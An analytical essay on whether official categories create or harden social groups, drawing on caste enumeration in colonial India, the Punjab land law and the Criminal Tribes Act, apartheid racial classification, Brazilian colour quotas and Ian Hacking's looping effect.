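A more prestigious caste name in the census brought no money, but in the Punjab, from June 1901, belonging to the right caste could help a person acquire land. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act, passed in 1900, let the government list certain castes as "agricultural tribes". Members of listed castes could no longer sell land permanently to anyone outside the list. A moneylender from outside the list could no longer seize a listed borrower's land for an unpaid debt, and could get at most the use of the land for twenty years. Chaudhary and Swamy (2018), in *A Policy of Credit Disruption*, explain that officials feared unrest if moneylenders dispossessed the peasantry in a border province that supplied many of the army's soldiers. They estimate that the Act reduced the number of registered mortgages by 59 per cent.

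Most Khatris were not among the "agricultural tribes" listed under the Punjab Land Alienation Act. In 1901, when Risley promoted them to Kshatriya rank in the census, the Act shut them out of much of the Punjab's land market.

People who wanted land could get around the Act by lobbying to have their caste listed, having a friend from a listed caste buy for them, or claiming to belong to a listed caste themselves. An official report for 1904–05 describes "menials that have acquired money" trying to have themselves recorded as members of agricultural tribes. Later reports mention whole groups applying to change their designation.

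*Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (Cassan 2013) used the census to estimate how many people did this. The caste tables for 1881 to 1921 give populations by district, but castes changed names and officials regrouped them. Cassan traced hundreds of these changes and combined the entries into 86 groups that can be compared across the forty years. Twenty-four of these groups were listed as agricultural in at least one district. Cassan counted any caste on the list by 1921 as agricultural for the whole period, so later additions to the list cannot make the agricultural population appear to grow.

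The method is a form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Comparing population totals would have misled, because the agricultural castes had been growing more slowly than the rest before the Act. Cassan therefore compared growth rates:

growth of a caste over a decade = a + b × Listed + c × After + d × (Listed × After)

"Listed" is 1 for agricultural castes and 0 for others, and "After" is 1 for the decades after 1901 and 0 for those before. The coefficient b is the gap in growth between listed and unlisted castes before the Act, c is the change in the growth of unlisted castes, and d is the change in the gap. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the Act. For British Punjab as a whole, b was about −1.8 percentage points and d was 8.0, so listed castes went from growing slightly more slowly than the others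 to growing about 6 points faster per decade.

The 8 points correspond to around 4 per cent of the unlisted population switching per decade, because each person who switched moved the gap twice, by leaving the unlisted castes and joining the listed ones, and the two groups were roughly equal in size. Cassan's exact calculation gives 656,177 people by 1921, which is 7.5 per cent of the population that had a reason to switch and 3.8 per cent of everyone in British Punjab.

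Epidemics might instead explain why the listed castes grew, since plague, malaria and influenza killed millions of people in these decades and may have killed more in some castes than in others. To check, Cassan looked at the princely states, which lay among the British districts and suffered the same epidemics but were not subject to the Act. The gap between the same two sets of castes hardly changed there. Measured against the princely states, the shift in the British districts was 10 to 13 points, though the higher estimates are less precise. Cassan also tested for breaks in 1891 and 1911, when there was no new law, and found none.

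Migration was harder to rule out, since members of listed castes had a reason to move into British Punjab and others had a reason to leave. The census recorded where people were born but did not tabulate migrants by caste. Cassan therefore assumed the worst case, in which every immigrant after 1901 belonged to a listed caste and every emigrant to an unlisted one, and removed them all from the comparison. This reduced the shift from 8.0 points to 5.5, so migration cannot be the whole explanation. It may still explain part of the shift, and the estimate of 7.5 per cent is not adjusted for it.

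The Act might also have made listed families better off, so that they had more children or lived longer. More births or better child survival should have given the listed castes a larger share of children under 11 in 1911, but their share was slightly smaller. They had slightly more people aged 39 or over, 22.93 per cent against 22.27 per cent. Removing that excess would have lowered their share of the population by 0.21 percentage points, compared with a rise of about 1.75 points since 1901. Cassan could not compare the age structures before the Act, because the census had not published ages by caste in this form before 1911. Even so, longer lives could explain only a small part of the rise.

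The shift was also larger where the reward was larger. The government had dug canals through the dry west of the province, and from 1902 it granted the irrigated land only to agricultural castes from selected districts. In those districts and the canal colonies, the growth gap moved by about 8.6 points, compared with 3.9 elsewhere. Cassan estimated that people who had switched caste received between 3.9 and 8.2 per cent of the land the government distributed from 1911 to 1931. The land records give only district totals, so Cassan calculated this range from the estimated number of switchers and the number of new landowners, and advises much more caution about it than about the population estimates. *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation* (2015), the version published in the *American Economic Journal*, reports the same figures.

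Clerks could in principle have produced the shift too, by becoming more willing to merge doubtful names into the big farming castes. But the Punjab census also covered the princely states, and a general change in coding should have shown up there.

Cassan writes of "manipulation" of identity and says that the data cannot establish a change of identity. That seems right, because the figures show only a change in what the census recorded, and nobody knows how many of the 656,177 married into the castes they claimed. The census had no connection with the officials who administered the Act, so people gained nothing by giving an enumerator the new name. This suggests that for some the claim was more than a lie told to land officials. They may have wanted to keep their answers consistent, or they may have come to use the name generally.

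Enumerators in the princely states also asked people their caste, decade after decade, but the balance between farming castes and others did not shift as it did across the border. The difference was due to the Act, which applied only across the border. At least for this kind of change, being counted was not enough unless people also had something to gain from the category.

### Seats, jobs and the Scheduled Castes

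As the British enlarged India's elected councils, they divided seats among communities, so each community's leaders had reason to care about its numbers. The Leaflet's *Names and numbers* describes population figures as a political weapon in this period. The number of untouchables mattered even to people who were not untouchable, because it could change the balance of seats between Hindus and Muslims.

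B. R. Ambedkar, the leading spokesman of the untouchable castes, wanted them to elect their own representatives. The British government agreed in August 1932. Gandhi, who thought this would divide the Hindus, began a fast against it, and in September the two sides settled on the Poona Pact. Untouchables would vote with other Hindus but would have about twice as many reserved seats as the British had offered. *The Politics of Representation* (2012), an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, points out that much scholarship treats the census as an instrument of colonial power and neglects how Dalits used it. They needed a population figure to claim a proportional share of seats, and the census was the only source of one.

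Counting untouchables required a definition, and there was no agreed one. Untouchability took different forms in different places, and a caste whose touch was considered polluting in one district might draw water from the common well in another. In the early 1930s, estimates of the number of untouchables in the United Provinces ranged from under one million to over twelve million. Officials had been calling them the "Depressed Classes", and Hutton proposed "exterior castes". The name that lasted was "Scheduled Castes", after the schedule, or list, of 1936.

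The Scheduled Castes were listed separately for each province. From then on, a person qualified by belonging to a caste on their province's list, however their neighbours treated them. Indian Christians did not qualify, so an untouchable family that converted to Christianity lost its claim to the reserved seats even if the village still would not let it use the well. The central government later reserved jobs too. In 1943 it set aside 8⅓ per cent of certain posts for the Scheduled Castes, and in 1946 it raised the figure to 12.5 per cent to match their share of the population.

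Leaders disagreed about whether it was better to belong to a large category or a distinct one. In Madras, Mysore and Hyderabad in 1931, activists asked census officials to stop counting untouchable castes separately and to combine them under names such as Adi-Dravida, "original Dravidian", which presented them as the first inhabitants of the south. The Jatavs of the western United Provinces wanted to be counted separately from the Chamars, the large leatherworking caste in which officials generally included them. The Jatavs' association said they were Kshatriyas descended from the ancient king Yadu, and in 1938 its secretary insisted that they neither ate with Chamars nor married them. The association still asked for a separate entry on the list of Scheduled Castes rather than removal from it.

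People could claim both royal descent and a place among the untouchables because the claims went to different audiences and brought different benefits, honour from the first and seats and jobs from the second. The secretary's letter is evidence of how the association described its members. It can't show whether they married only one another, because an association that wants a separate entry will naturally say that they did. Many people in the region now call themselves Jatavs and not Chamars, so the name has become an identity. But the campaign for the name was older than the list, so the list probably helped the change along more than it started it.

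Before 1936, whether a caste was untouchable was a matter of local opinion and degree, but the list made it an official legal status that a caste either had or did not have.

### The Criminal Tribes Act

The Criminal Tribes Act left people much less room to respond than the census, under which a Khatri could petition and a Punjabi labourer could try a new caste name. The government passed the Act in 1871, as the first general census was getting under way, and it did not depend on anyone's answers. If a provincial government believed that a "tribe, gang or class of persons" was addicted to serious crime, it could ask the Government of India for permission to declare the whole group criminal. The courts could not question the declaration. A magistrate then made a register of the members, and the police could tell them where to live, call them to roll-calls and arrest them for travelling without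 a pass. Unlike the census, which published totals, the register named individuals, and the police used it to find them.

The Act at first covered only parts of northern India. A new version in 1911 applied to the whole country and let officials fingerprint everyone on a register. In the following years the Madras government used it against the Piramalai Kallars, a caste living west of Madurai. Some Kallars stole cattle or charged villages for protection against theft, and many others farmed, but the register did not distinguish between them. In April 1920 villagers in Perungamanallur refused to be registered, and the police opened fire and killed more than a dozen of them. Registration continued, and Kallar men with no convictions had to report to the police at night because of the caste they were born into.

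None of this required the Kallars to accept that they were criminals, and Perungamanallur is good evidence that they did not. The Act changed how officials treated them. It could also change the next set of crime figures, because breaking its rules was an offence. A farmer who went to a wedding in the next district without a pass could go to prison, and his conviction would add to the recorded crimes by Kallars. This feedback could occur even if nobody stole more than before or thought of themselves differently. It is hard to say how much of the recorded crime arose this way. Finding out would require separate figures for thefts and for breaches of the Act, and a comparison with similar villages that the police left unregistered.

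India repealed the Act in 1952. The communities it had covered, several million people with different languages and occupations, became known as the Denotified Tribes, and some have since organised under that name. The Tamil Nadu state government described them as "denotified communities". Kallars and others there campaigned to have their certificates say "denotified tribes" again, because the wording could affect their access to central government benefits.

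## Did counting create the groups?

In the Punjab, several hundred thousand people reported a different caste after a law made it advantageous to do so. Some historians make a much larger claim, that British enumeration and classification turned caste into the main division of Indian society. In *The Abiding Binary*, Banerjee describes this scholarship as arguing that these techniques "came to produce in India critical social categories such as caste". "Produce" could mean that officials hardened divisions Indians already lived by or that they created new ones.

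### The case that the census remade caste

The anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued in an essay written around 1970 that the census "objectified" Indian society. In his account, people had followed the customs of their caste without describing them as a system. A census question required them to treat caste as something a person has, which they could name, compare and argue about. Cohn expected this to affect educated Indians most, since they did much of the census work. If each enumerator in 1881 covered about 300 people, the government needed more than 800,000 enumerators, and each had to ask his neighbours about their caste and decide whether to accept the answers.

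Arjun Appadurai, also an anthropologist, added an argument about numbers. Earlier Indian rulers had mostly counted what they could tax, but British officials counted everybody and published totals by caste for whole provinces. A Teli had always known roughly how many oil-pressers lived nearby, but nobody could have told him how many there were in the province. Once the totals were in print, a caste leader could compare his caste's total with a rival's and ask for a proportional share of jobs or seats. In Appadurai's account, counting in this way detached castes from the local arrangements of land, work and worship that had given them their meaning. The job quotas of the 1940s are good evidence for the part about numbers, because the government could not have matched the Scheduled Castes' quota to their share of the population without a count.

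The historian Nicholas Dirks made the broadest version of the argument in *Castes of Mind* (2001). He had earlier studied Pudukkottai, a small Tamil kingdom where a family's standing depended heavily on the land and honours it received from the king. Caste was one affiliation among several there, alongside lineages, temple communities and territorial groups. British rule left such kings with little power, and officials came to treat caste as the key to all the other affiliations. Dirks accepted that caste existed before the British, but he thought they had made it into a single system that was supposed to explain all of Indian society.

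Ahmed (2019) places Cohn and Appadurai among the scholars who think the British consciously devised or exploited these categories, and Dirks among those who combine several explanations. The first description fits Cohn poorly, because the objectification he describes could have happened without a plan, even if every official had only wanted an accurate table.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence comes mainly from officials and caste leaders. Most villagers met an enumerator for a few minutes once every ten years, if at all, and neither the census reports nor the petitions can show whether they thought differently about their caste afterwards.

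### Caste before the census

Between 1658 and 1664, Munhata Nainsi, a minister of the kingdom of Marwar in western Rajasthan, directed a survey that counted the households of its main market towns by caste. Peabody (2001), in *Cents, Sense, Census*, argues that this and later Indian counts helped shape the first known colonial census of the region, which Alexander Boileau took in 1835 in Marwar and three neighbouring kingdoms. The British therefore took over categories that already served local political purposes, of which they were at first only dimly aware. Guha (2003), in *The Politics of Identity and Enumeration in India c. 1600–1990*, covers a longer period and similarly argues that Indian states counted people by community long before the British did, and that the communities had clear enough boundaries to be counted.

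These counts disprove any claim that the British were the first to count Indians by caste, but they weaken Appadurai's argument much less. Nainsi counted households in the towns of one kingdom for its government, and no merchant in Marwar could have bought the results and used them to demand a share of the kingdom's offices. Peabody does not claim an easy continuity between these counts and the British ones either.

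Governments were also judging disputes over caste rank before the census. In the 1740s the Maratha king Shahu, who held court at Satara in western India, employed Kayastha clerks as a counterweight to his Brahmin officials. The Brahmins said that the Kayasthas were of Shudra varna and unfit to advise a king. Early in 1749 a party of Kayasthas travelled to Prayag, on the Ganges, and persuaded local priests to perform a great Vedic sacrifice that would confirm the Kayasthas' higher status. They hired Muslim soldiers to guard the sacrificial fire. When the news got out, Brahmin leaders had the priests expelled from their caste.

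The king then summoned scholars to settle what the Kayasthas were, and some 10,000 Brahmins waited in the streets for the verdict. The texts before the assembly included the *Jativiveka*, a Sanskrit treatise of the fourteenth or fifteenth century by a provincial Brahmin named Gopinatha. It listed the region's jatis with their occupations, ritual rights and places in the varna order. The assembly ruled against the Kayasthas. Forty years later, opponents confined dozens of Kayastha leaders to their houses until they accepted a list of ritual restrictions, which state officials then had orders to enforce.

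The Khatris' protest of 1901 was mild by comparison. In both disputes a caste of educated men contested its varna before a government, and both sides quoted books. Early British officials used the same book, the *Jativiveka*, which Arthur Steele cited in the 1820s while compiling an account of Hindu law and custom for the courts of Bombay. But nobody at Satara asked how many Kayasthas there were, and their number would not have affected the verdict.

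Padmanabh Samarendra concludes that caste in its modern sense began with the census. But the Kayasthas of 1749 were already a caste if the word means a named group with members, rivals and a rank that a state would enforce. Samarendra may well be right if it means a standard unit into which officials could sort every Hindu from Kashmir to the far south, but that claim is about an official idea of caste and doesn't show that any particular jati was new.

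*The “Criminal Tribe” in India before the British* (Piliavsky, 2015) traces the stereotype of castes who are born robbers to before colonial rule, much as Peabody did for the caste count. Piliavsky finds the stereotype in ancient legal texts, folktales, Mughal sources and the accounts of early European travellers, although many historians hold that the British invented it. The Criminal Tribes Act still added something new, since it let the police put every Piramalai Kallar on a register.

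In *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999), Susan Bayly argues that caste had been spreading and stiffening since about 1700, well before officials had the means to classify the population. As the Mughal empire weakened, new rulers sought Kshatriya titles and employed Brahmins and traders who cared about caste rules. In the nineteenth century, herders and soldiers settled down to farm, and many adopted the caste norms of their neighbours. If caste was already becoming firmer before the first count, historians cannot attribute all of its hardening between 1871 and 1931 to the census. Cassan could subtract the pre-1901 trend among farming castes in the Punjab, but nobody can do the same for India as a whole because there are no comparable figures from before 1871.

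Even on Bayly's account, the colonial state explains a good deal. A long trend towards stricter marriage rules would not by itself have led leaders to petition census commissioners or base arguments on provincial totals.

### Who used the figures

Cohn and Dirks treat knowledge of caste as a foundation of British power. Fuller (2015), in *Anthropologists and Viceroys*, tests this claim on Ibbetson and Risley, the two officials who knew most about caste. Both reached high office in the central government in 1902, and both took part in the partition of Bengal and in the reforms of 1906–9 that enlarged the legislative councils. Ibbetson had earlier helped shape land policy in the Punjab. If caste ethnography guided British policy anywhere, it should have guided the papers these men wrote, but Fuller found that it had little influence on them. The government worried mainly about the educated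 urban middle class that supported nationalism, and its ethnographers had collected nothing about that class because they studied "traditional" rural society.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the British ruled through their knowledge of caste. It is weaker evidence against an effect on Indians, because a category could affect people's lives without good scholarship behind it. The Punjab land law listed particular castes, and people changed the caste they reported, whatever Ibbetson's reasons for supporting the law. Fuller's companion article, *Colonial Anthropology and the Decline of the Raj* (2015), makes a concession to Cohn by describing how officials treated castes and religious communities as separate, countable "things". It also points out that official anthropologists never satisfactorily identified the untouchable castes, although the law of 1935 gave those castes reserved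 seats.

In *Numbers as a Means to Power*, Pritam Singh disputes the view that the census was a colonial instrument for dividing Indians. Singh argues that the lower castes were among those who benefited from the caste tables. The figures showed how few of them had schooling or official posts, and their leaders used this to claim a place in public life. Upper-caste nationalists and reformers saw those claims as divisions created by the census. In Singh's view, demands from these nationalists and reformers led the government to drop caste from the 1941 census, a severe setback for the castes that had been using the numbers.

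Leo Amery, by contrast, told Parliament that the question had been kept and that only the war had limited the tables. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a government that had to save money could have chosen to cut tables that influential people disliked. Whatever the reason, lower-caste leaders did not get new all-India totals.

Singh and Appadurai both argue that published totals became a means of making political claims, but they disagree about whether that was a misfortune. One Madiga leader cited the census to show that his caste had two dozen professional men among 800,000 people. He already knew that other castes excluded Madigas, but he needed the figures to make officials in Madras answer for it. The census may have made a division more political in such cases, but the exclusion existed before the census did.

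### The decades without a count

If regular counting kept caste politics going, caste should have mattered less in the decades after 1931, when most castes went uncounted. For a time, some people thought caste was fading. In *Beyond Caste*, Guha recalls being hardly aware of caste distinctions while growing up in the 1960s as the son of civil servants. He later attributed this to a deliberate effort by the middle class of the time and to a private school full of privileged children.

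The last census with full caste tables was about sixty years old when V. P. Singh's government decided in 1990 to reserve 27 per cent of central government jobs for OBCs. The Mandal Commission had proposed this ten years earlier. Violent protests followed the decision, mainly in the north. During the 1990s parties based on caste overtook parties based on class in Indian elections, and Guha writes that no major party can now ignore the caste of a constituency's voters.

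Meanwhile, other parts of caste weakened. In 1857 a rumour that the army's new cartridges carried cow and pig fat helped set off a rebellion. In the early 1980s, Guha recounts, merchants in northern India sold millions of tins of "vegetable" cooking fat that contained beef tallow. Newspapers published furious coverage for a few months, the authorities prosecuted the firm, and hardly anyone sought ritual purification. So "hardening" describes caste as a political identity in these decades much better than it describes caste as a set of purity rules.

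Caste remained a basis of politics for sixty years without new figures. Guha argues that states and political interests keep caste going when they attach advantages to it, and that neither a census nor Hinduism is essential. The Dutch, who ruled much of Sri Lanka before 1796, enforced caste in a mainly Buddhist country because they levied taxes and forced labour according to caste occupation. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth described a caste system that served landowners in the Swat valley, in what is now Pakistan, where almost everyone was Muslim.

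These decades cannot show that the earlier counts made no difference, because an identity may outlast whatever strengthened it. A supporter of Cohn could also fairly reply that India kept using the old figures after it stopped counting caste. According to *Census and caste enumeration*, the government's reliance on them to identify OBCs led to strong calls for a caste question in 2001, which the government refused.

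The Scheduled Castes offer a partial comparison, since officials kept counting them every ten years but did not count the OBCs. If political strength depended on fresh figures, OBC politics should have been clearly weaker than Scheduled Caste politics, but it was not, at least by the 1990s, when OBC leaders governed Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. However, the OBCs were also far more numerous, and the two categories received reserved jobs at different times, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of counting. A proper test would need some Indian states to have kept the caste tables while similar states dropped them, but every state dropped them at the same time.

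### Census categories and ethnic conflict

Countries differ in whether they count ethnic groups, and Lieberman and Prerna Singh (2017) used those differences in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*. They collected census questionnaires from around the world and noted whether each asked about race, tribe, religion, language, caste or indigenous status. Their data for 1946 to 2005 have 6,638 entries, one for each country in each year. In about 74 per cent of the entries the country has some form of ethnic enumeration, but in only 2.3 per cent does it count caste.

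They then estimated how much likelier conflict was after a country had counted ethnic groups. In simplified form, the model is:

log odds of conflict = a + b × Counted + controls

"Counted" is 1 if an ethnic question had appeared on the census and 0 if it had not. The controls include national income, population, colonial history and type of government. Raising *e* to the power b gives the factor by which enumeration multiplies the odds. Because diverse countries might both count groups and have more conflict, Lieberman and Singh also added seven measures of ethnic diversity and ethnic power, one or two at a time. The results stayed within these ranges:

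| Measure of conflict | Period | b | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent ethnic conflict, by country | 1990–96 | 1.92 to 2.21 | 7 to 9 |
| Communal conflict, by decade | 1950–2000 | 1.10 to 1.47 | 3 to 4 |
| Start of an ethnic war, by year | 1946–2005 | 0.76 to 1.07 | 2 to 3 |

New ethnic wars began in only 1.6 per cent of country-years, so doubling or tripling the odds might raise a country's risk from 1 per cent a year to 2 or 3 per cent. No single country or region accounted for the pattern. Where a census recorded both language and religion, however, the association with war was significant only if the two divisions largely coincided, meaning that most people who shared a language also shared a religion.

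Governments may also count groups because those groups are already in conflict, which would produce the same figures. Lieberman and Singh call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and accept that states cannot count categories that have no basis in society. But they argue that diversity alone does not determine which differences become political. An anthropological survey found more than 1,000 ethnic groups in late nineteenth-century Africa, with some diversity in the territory of every present-day country except Lesotho and Swaziland. Yet in several of the diverse countries, later researchers found no ethnic group that mattered in national politics.

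That is a fair answer to the claim that diversity explains everything, but it does not account for hostility. Two countries can have the same mix of languages and religions but different histories of violence, and the one with the worse history may be more likely to put ethnicity on its census. In Myanmar, Crisis Group's *Counting the Costs* (2014) reported that the first census in over thirty years had inflamed ethnic and religious tensions at a critical moment in the peace process. That process followed decades of civil war. A data set would correctly show a census followed by tension, but there was also tension before the census.

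Comparing each country with itself over time would remove lasting differences of this kind. Lieberman and Singh did this for another outcome, the number of ethnic groups that matter in national politics. Comparisons between countries suggested that enumeration was associated with about one and a half to two additional groups. When the data included China, Russia and the Soviet Union, the comparison within countries gave a coefficient indistinguishable from zero (−0.036, standard error 0.099). These were the only cases with more than 20 such groups, and Lieberman and Singh excluded them from their main analysis as extreme outliers. Excluding them is defensible, but the result that best guards against reverse causation depends on it. The outcome measure also has a weakness, because experts who judge which groups matter in a country may take their list from its census.

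These figures come from the supplement to *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, which appeared in January 2017. The journal published a corrigendum to the article on 1 November 2017, so anyone reusing the estimates should check them against it.

*Consociationalism and the politics of the census* helps explain why a count would cause trouble in one place and not in another. It compares Bosnia and Northern Ireland, which both share power between communities. Bosnia's constitution reserves offices for named peoples, while Northern Ireland distributes most ministries according to the votes parties win. The article proposed that groups would mobilise around a census under the first arrangement but not under the second. The evidence supported this, although other features of the two systems also mattered. A Bosnian party has reason to campaign over how people fill in the form if it expects the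 totals to be used in arguments about who gets which office.

### Racial classification in South Africa

In South Africa, a census answer could give a person a legal race, whereas an enumerator's entry in India did not give anyone a legal caste. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to assign everyone to a racial group, starting with the returns of the 1951 census. The original groups were White, Native and Coloured, the last mostly people of mixed descent. Residence, schooling and many jobs depended on the assigned group.

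Miquel Pellicer and Vimal Ranchhod measured how being classified as White rather than Coloured affected people's incomes. They needed to compare similar people to whom officials had given different labels, because families whom officials classified as White already had more land, money and education in 1948. A simple comparison of White and Coloured incomes would not have separated the effect of the label from those earlier advantages.

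Ranchhod (2020), in *Measuring the economic benefits of Whiteness during apartheid*, explains that officials had no systematic records of ancestry when they began classifying people, so they classified those born before the 1951 census mainly by appearance and social acceptance. They could classify children born later by looking up the parents' classifications. Ranchhod imagines a couple of ambiguous appearance with two fair-skinned daughters, one born in 1950 and the other in 1952. The elder could pass as White, but the younger would be Coloured if officials had by then classified either parent as Coloured.

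No data set follows such sisters, so the economists compared whole birth cohorts in the censuses of 1980, 1991 and 1996. Among people born after the 1951 census, the share classified as White dropped abruptly. In simplified form, their estimate was:

effect of White classification = change in average income at the cut-off ÷ change in share classified as White

Suppose, using invented figures, that the White share fell by 2 percentage points at the cut-off and average annual income fell by 1,200 rand. If the change of label caused the whole fall in income, a White label was worth 1,200 ÷ 0.02, or 60,000 rand a year. The method assumes that nothing else affecting incomes changed so suddenly for people born after the census.

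In the published version, *Understanding the effects of racial classification in Apartheid South Africa* (2022), Pellicer and Ranchhod estimate that being classified as White rather than Coloured raised men's incomes more than fourfold, which amounts to over 90 per cent of the difference in average income between the two groups. The findings for women were inconclusive. SALDRU (2017), a research unit at the University of Cape Town, had reported preliminary estimates of more than threefold and about 80 per cent. The exact multiple is therefore less certain than the conclusion that the effect was very large. The working paper also found that White classification gave men 3.7 more years of schooling, so much of the benefit probably began in childhood.

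The estimates apply only to people near the official line between White and Coloured. They leave out Africans, the majority of the population and the group apartheid treated worst, because the censuses of the period did not cover the "homelands" to which the government had assigned many Africans.

The racial division that apartheid enforced already existed. Bowker and Star (2020) describe legal separation and inequality from the early days of Dutch settlement, alongside relationships across the racial line, and say that the laws of 1950 made the classification much stricter. A child of parents with different labels got one label for life unless officials agreed to change it, and the label affected what the child could earn. Many people near the racial line understood the value of their label. In 1968 officials reclassified 91 people from Coloured to White, all at their own request. They reclassified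 nine from White to Coloured, only one of whom had asked. The income estimates cannot show how any of these people thought of themselves.

### Colour and quotas in Brazil

Brazilian surveys come closer to measuring identity because they asked people to describe themselves before showing them the official list. Brazil has recorded race or colour in most censuses since 1872. The main categories are *branco* (white), *pardo* (brown) and *preto* (black). For more than a century the answer had few consequences, and many Brazilians preferred other words in daily life, especially *moreno*, which can describe a wide range of brown complexions. From 2001, universities and government employers began to reserve places for people in the *pardo* and *preto* categories. Of the country's 95 public universities, 37 had some form of affirmative action in admissions by 2007.

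Bailey, Fialho and Loveman (2018), in *How States Make Race*, compared national surveys of the urban population from before this change (1995, 5,081 respondents) and after it (2008, 2,982 respondents). Interviewers first asked people to describe their colour in their own words, then to choose a census category. For each category, the researchers calculated how many of the people who chose it had used the same word in their open answer.

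| Category chosen from the list | Had used the same word unprompted, 1995 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| *Branco* | 73% | 83% |
| *Pardo* | 18% | 45% |
| *Preto* | 29.5% | 27% |

The change for *pardo* is striking, and it remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, sex and region. Few people had used this official word for themselves, but within thirteen years it was ordinary. Even *branco*, which brought no quota, became more common as a self-description among people who chose it from the list, though fewer people chose it overall. Bailey and colleagues suggest that whiteness had come to be defined more narrowly.

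The quotas covered *preto* as well as *pardo*, but the word *preto* did not catch on. It carried a heavy stigma, and Brazil's black movement had spent years promoting *negro* instead. Among people who chose *preto* from the list in 2008, only about 7 per cent of those with a college education were likely to have used the word unprompted, compared with 34 per cent of those with an elementary education. Attaching a benefit to a category was therefore not enough to make people adopt its name when they preferred another. The movement also wanted *pardos* to call themselves *negros*, and the quotas may have made that less likely by giving new importance to *pardo* as an intermediate category.

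Bailey and colleagues conclude that the Brazilian state is making race "but not from scratch". The surveys cannot separate the effect of the quotas from the effects of everything else that happened between 1995 and 2008, including the campaigns that won the quotas. Each survey also sampled different people, and there was no similar country without quotas for comparison.

Bailey's *Unmixing for Race Making in Brazil* describes a survey experiment in which only some respondents heard a mention of quotas for black people before they classified themselves. The mention nearly doubled the share who chose "black". Since the two groups differed only in the wording they heard, the wording explains the difference. But the effect was on an answer in an interview, and nobody knows whether those respondents still described themselves differently the next day.

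Brazilians still move between the categories. N-IUSSP's *Estimating years lived across racial categories in Brazil* reports 2026 research on how people's racial classification changes over their lives. In the 2022 census, 10.2 per cent of the population chose *preto*, up from 7.6 per cent in 2010. They chose from an official list, so the increase doesn't show whether people use the word more in conversation. It does suggest that the boundaries remain much looser than those of apartheid, under which people needed an official's consent to change category.

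### Hardening and creation

Brazil before 2001 resembles the princely states that Cassan compared with the British Punjab. In both places, officials asked people for their group over several decades, with little traceable effect. Once land or university places depended on the answers, the answers changed. In South Africa, the label also determined how others treated people, whether or not they accepted it. These cases are the best support for the view that official categories can harden groups, and they suggest that the use of the categories matters more than the counting. The cross-country figures are consistent with this view but could not establish it alone, because causation could also run the other way.

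The Indian evidence is more consistent with the count itself having had an effect. Caste leaders petitioned over names that brought no land or jobs, so they valued honour in an official document. Governments that divide seats by population also need population figures. This evidence firmly supports Appadurai's argument that totals changed how leaders made claims. Cohn argues that being asked about caste changed how ordinary people understood it, which is plausible but lacks this kind of evidence.

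None of the quantitative studies can show that a classification created a group, because measuring a change in the number of *pardos* or of Punjabi farming castes requires the category to exist at the start. A claim of creation has to rest on historical records, and for the jatis those records are mostly evidence against it. The Kayasthas were fighting over their rank in 1749, and Nainsi's officials were counting castes in Marwar nearly a century before that.

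The broad categories that governments assembled from many castes are better candidates for groups created by counting. The category Other Backward Classes (OBC) did not exist in 1871. Before commissions grouped them as "backward", many of the castes on the central list shared no name, did not intermarry and often did not know of one another. In the 1990s politicians built powerful alliances under that label. Commissions and quotas were mainly responsible for forming the group, using data from the 1931 census. It is still doubtful whether OBCs are a community or only an alliance. Most families on the list still marry within their own caste, and in many states the large OBC alliances have since given way to parties that rely on a single caste.

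## A model of feedback between a category and the people in it

The families on the central OBC list existed long before the label, so whether officials created a group by listing them depends on what it means to create a kind of person. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking worked on that question for more than twenty years, mostly with examples from psychiatry and medicine. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) explains that he coined "making up people" to describe how a new classification creates a new way to be a person. He coined "looping effect" to describe how classifying people changes them, so that the classification no longer fits them well and experts then have to revise it.

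### Hacking's looping effect

Hacking's clearest example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients, who at first showed the symptoms their doctors expected, including two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description, and therapists began drawing out more personalities as part of the treatment. In 1991 Hacking visited a "split" bar, a counterpart to gay bars that he had once predicted would never exist.

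Hacking distinguishes two claims about what had come into existence. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that by 1985 people experienced themselves as multiple personalities and dealt with family, friends and employers as such, which nobody did in 1955. Hacking believes both, but means only the second by "making up people". The difference is plainer with autism, which he discusses in *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books. There were surely people in 1950 whom doctors would now call high-functioning autists, so it would be false to say that none existed, but none of them could live as one because nobody had the idea.

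By this test, officials did not make up the Kayasthas, but they did make up the OBCs to some extent, since in 1871 nobody could apply for a job or seek votes as a member of an OBC.

Hacking argues that a classification affects people through institutions such as clinics and talk shows, through experts, and through what everyone believes they know about the people in question, not through its name alone. Empires had similar institutions. Hacking imagines the officials of ancient Persia sorting subjects for their own convenience. He suggests that some peoples did not exist as peoples until the empire had classified, organised and taxed them, and that administration, and sometimes revolt, "cemented" others. But he leaves race and ethnicity out of his main argument, because he thinks they are much older than any science and that imperial classification is largely a matter of brute power. Applying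 his ideas to caste therefore extends them.

In a 1999 book, Hacking contrasted "interactive kinds", whose members can react to being classified, with "indifferent kinds", whose members cannot. For example, a woman may learn that officials regard her as a refugee and act accordingly. Quarks and tuberculosis bacteria are indifferent kinds because they cannot know how they are classified, though people can still affect the bacteria in other ways, such as with a vaccine. By 2007 Hacking had given up the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class, but he still thought that people and classifications interact.

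Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, had a different reason for doubting the boundary. Early humans bred the tamer wolves, and the animals changed so much that people needed new categories, such as "dog" and eventually "golden retriever". The dogs never knew anyone had classified them. Hacking himself accepted that refugees who speak no English may take on the characteristics of the category because of how others treat them. A label can therefore change people who have never heard it if someone with power over them uses it.

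The philosopher Jonathan Tsou (2025) raises a more damaging objection in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*. He accepts that people react to classifications, and that a diagnosis of depression will change how a patient behaves. But he argues that doctors need to revise their idea of depression only if a significant number of patients change in the same way, and by enough that the old criteria stop fitting. If some patients hide their sadness, some talk about it more and the rest carry on as before, the definition can stay as it is. He thinks this is common, especially where a category corresponds to something biological, such as the extra chromosome in Down syndrome, which no reaction to the diagnosis can remove.

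Tsou is right that a reaction to a category does not by itself create a feedback loop. Caste is not fixed by a chromosome, but it still matters whether people react alike. A reward can make many people react in the same way, which may be why the response to the Punjab land law shows up in census tables when most private reactions to an enumerator's question do not.

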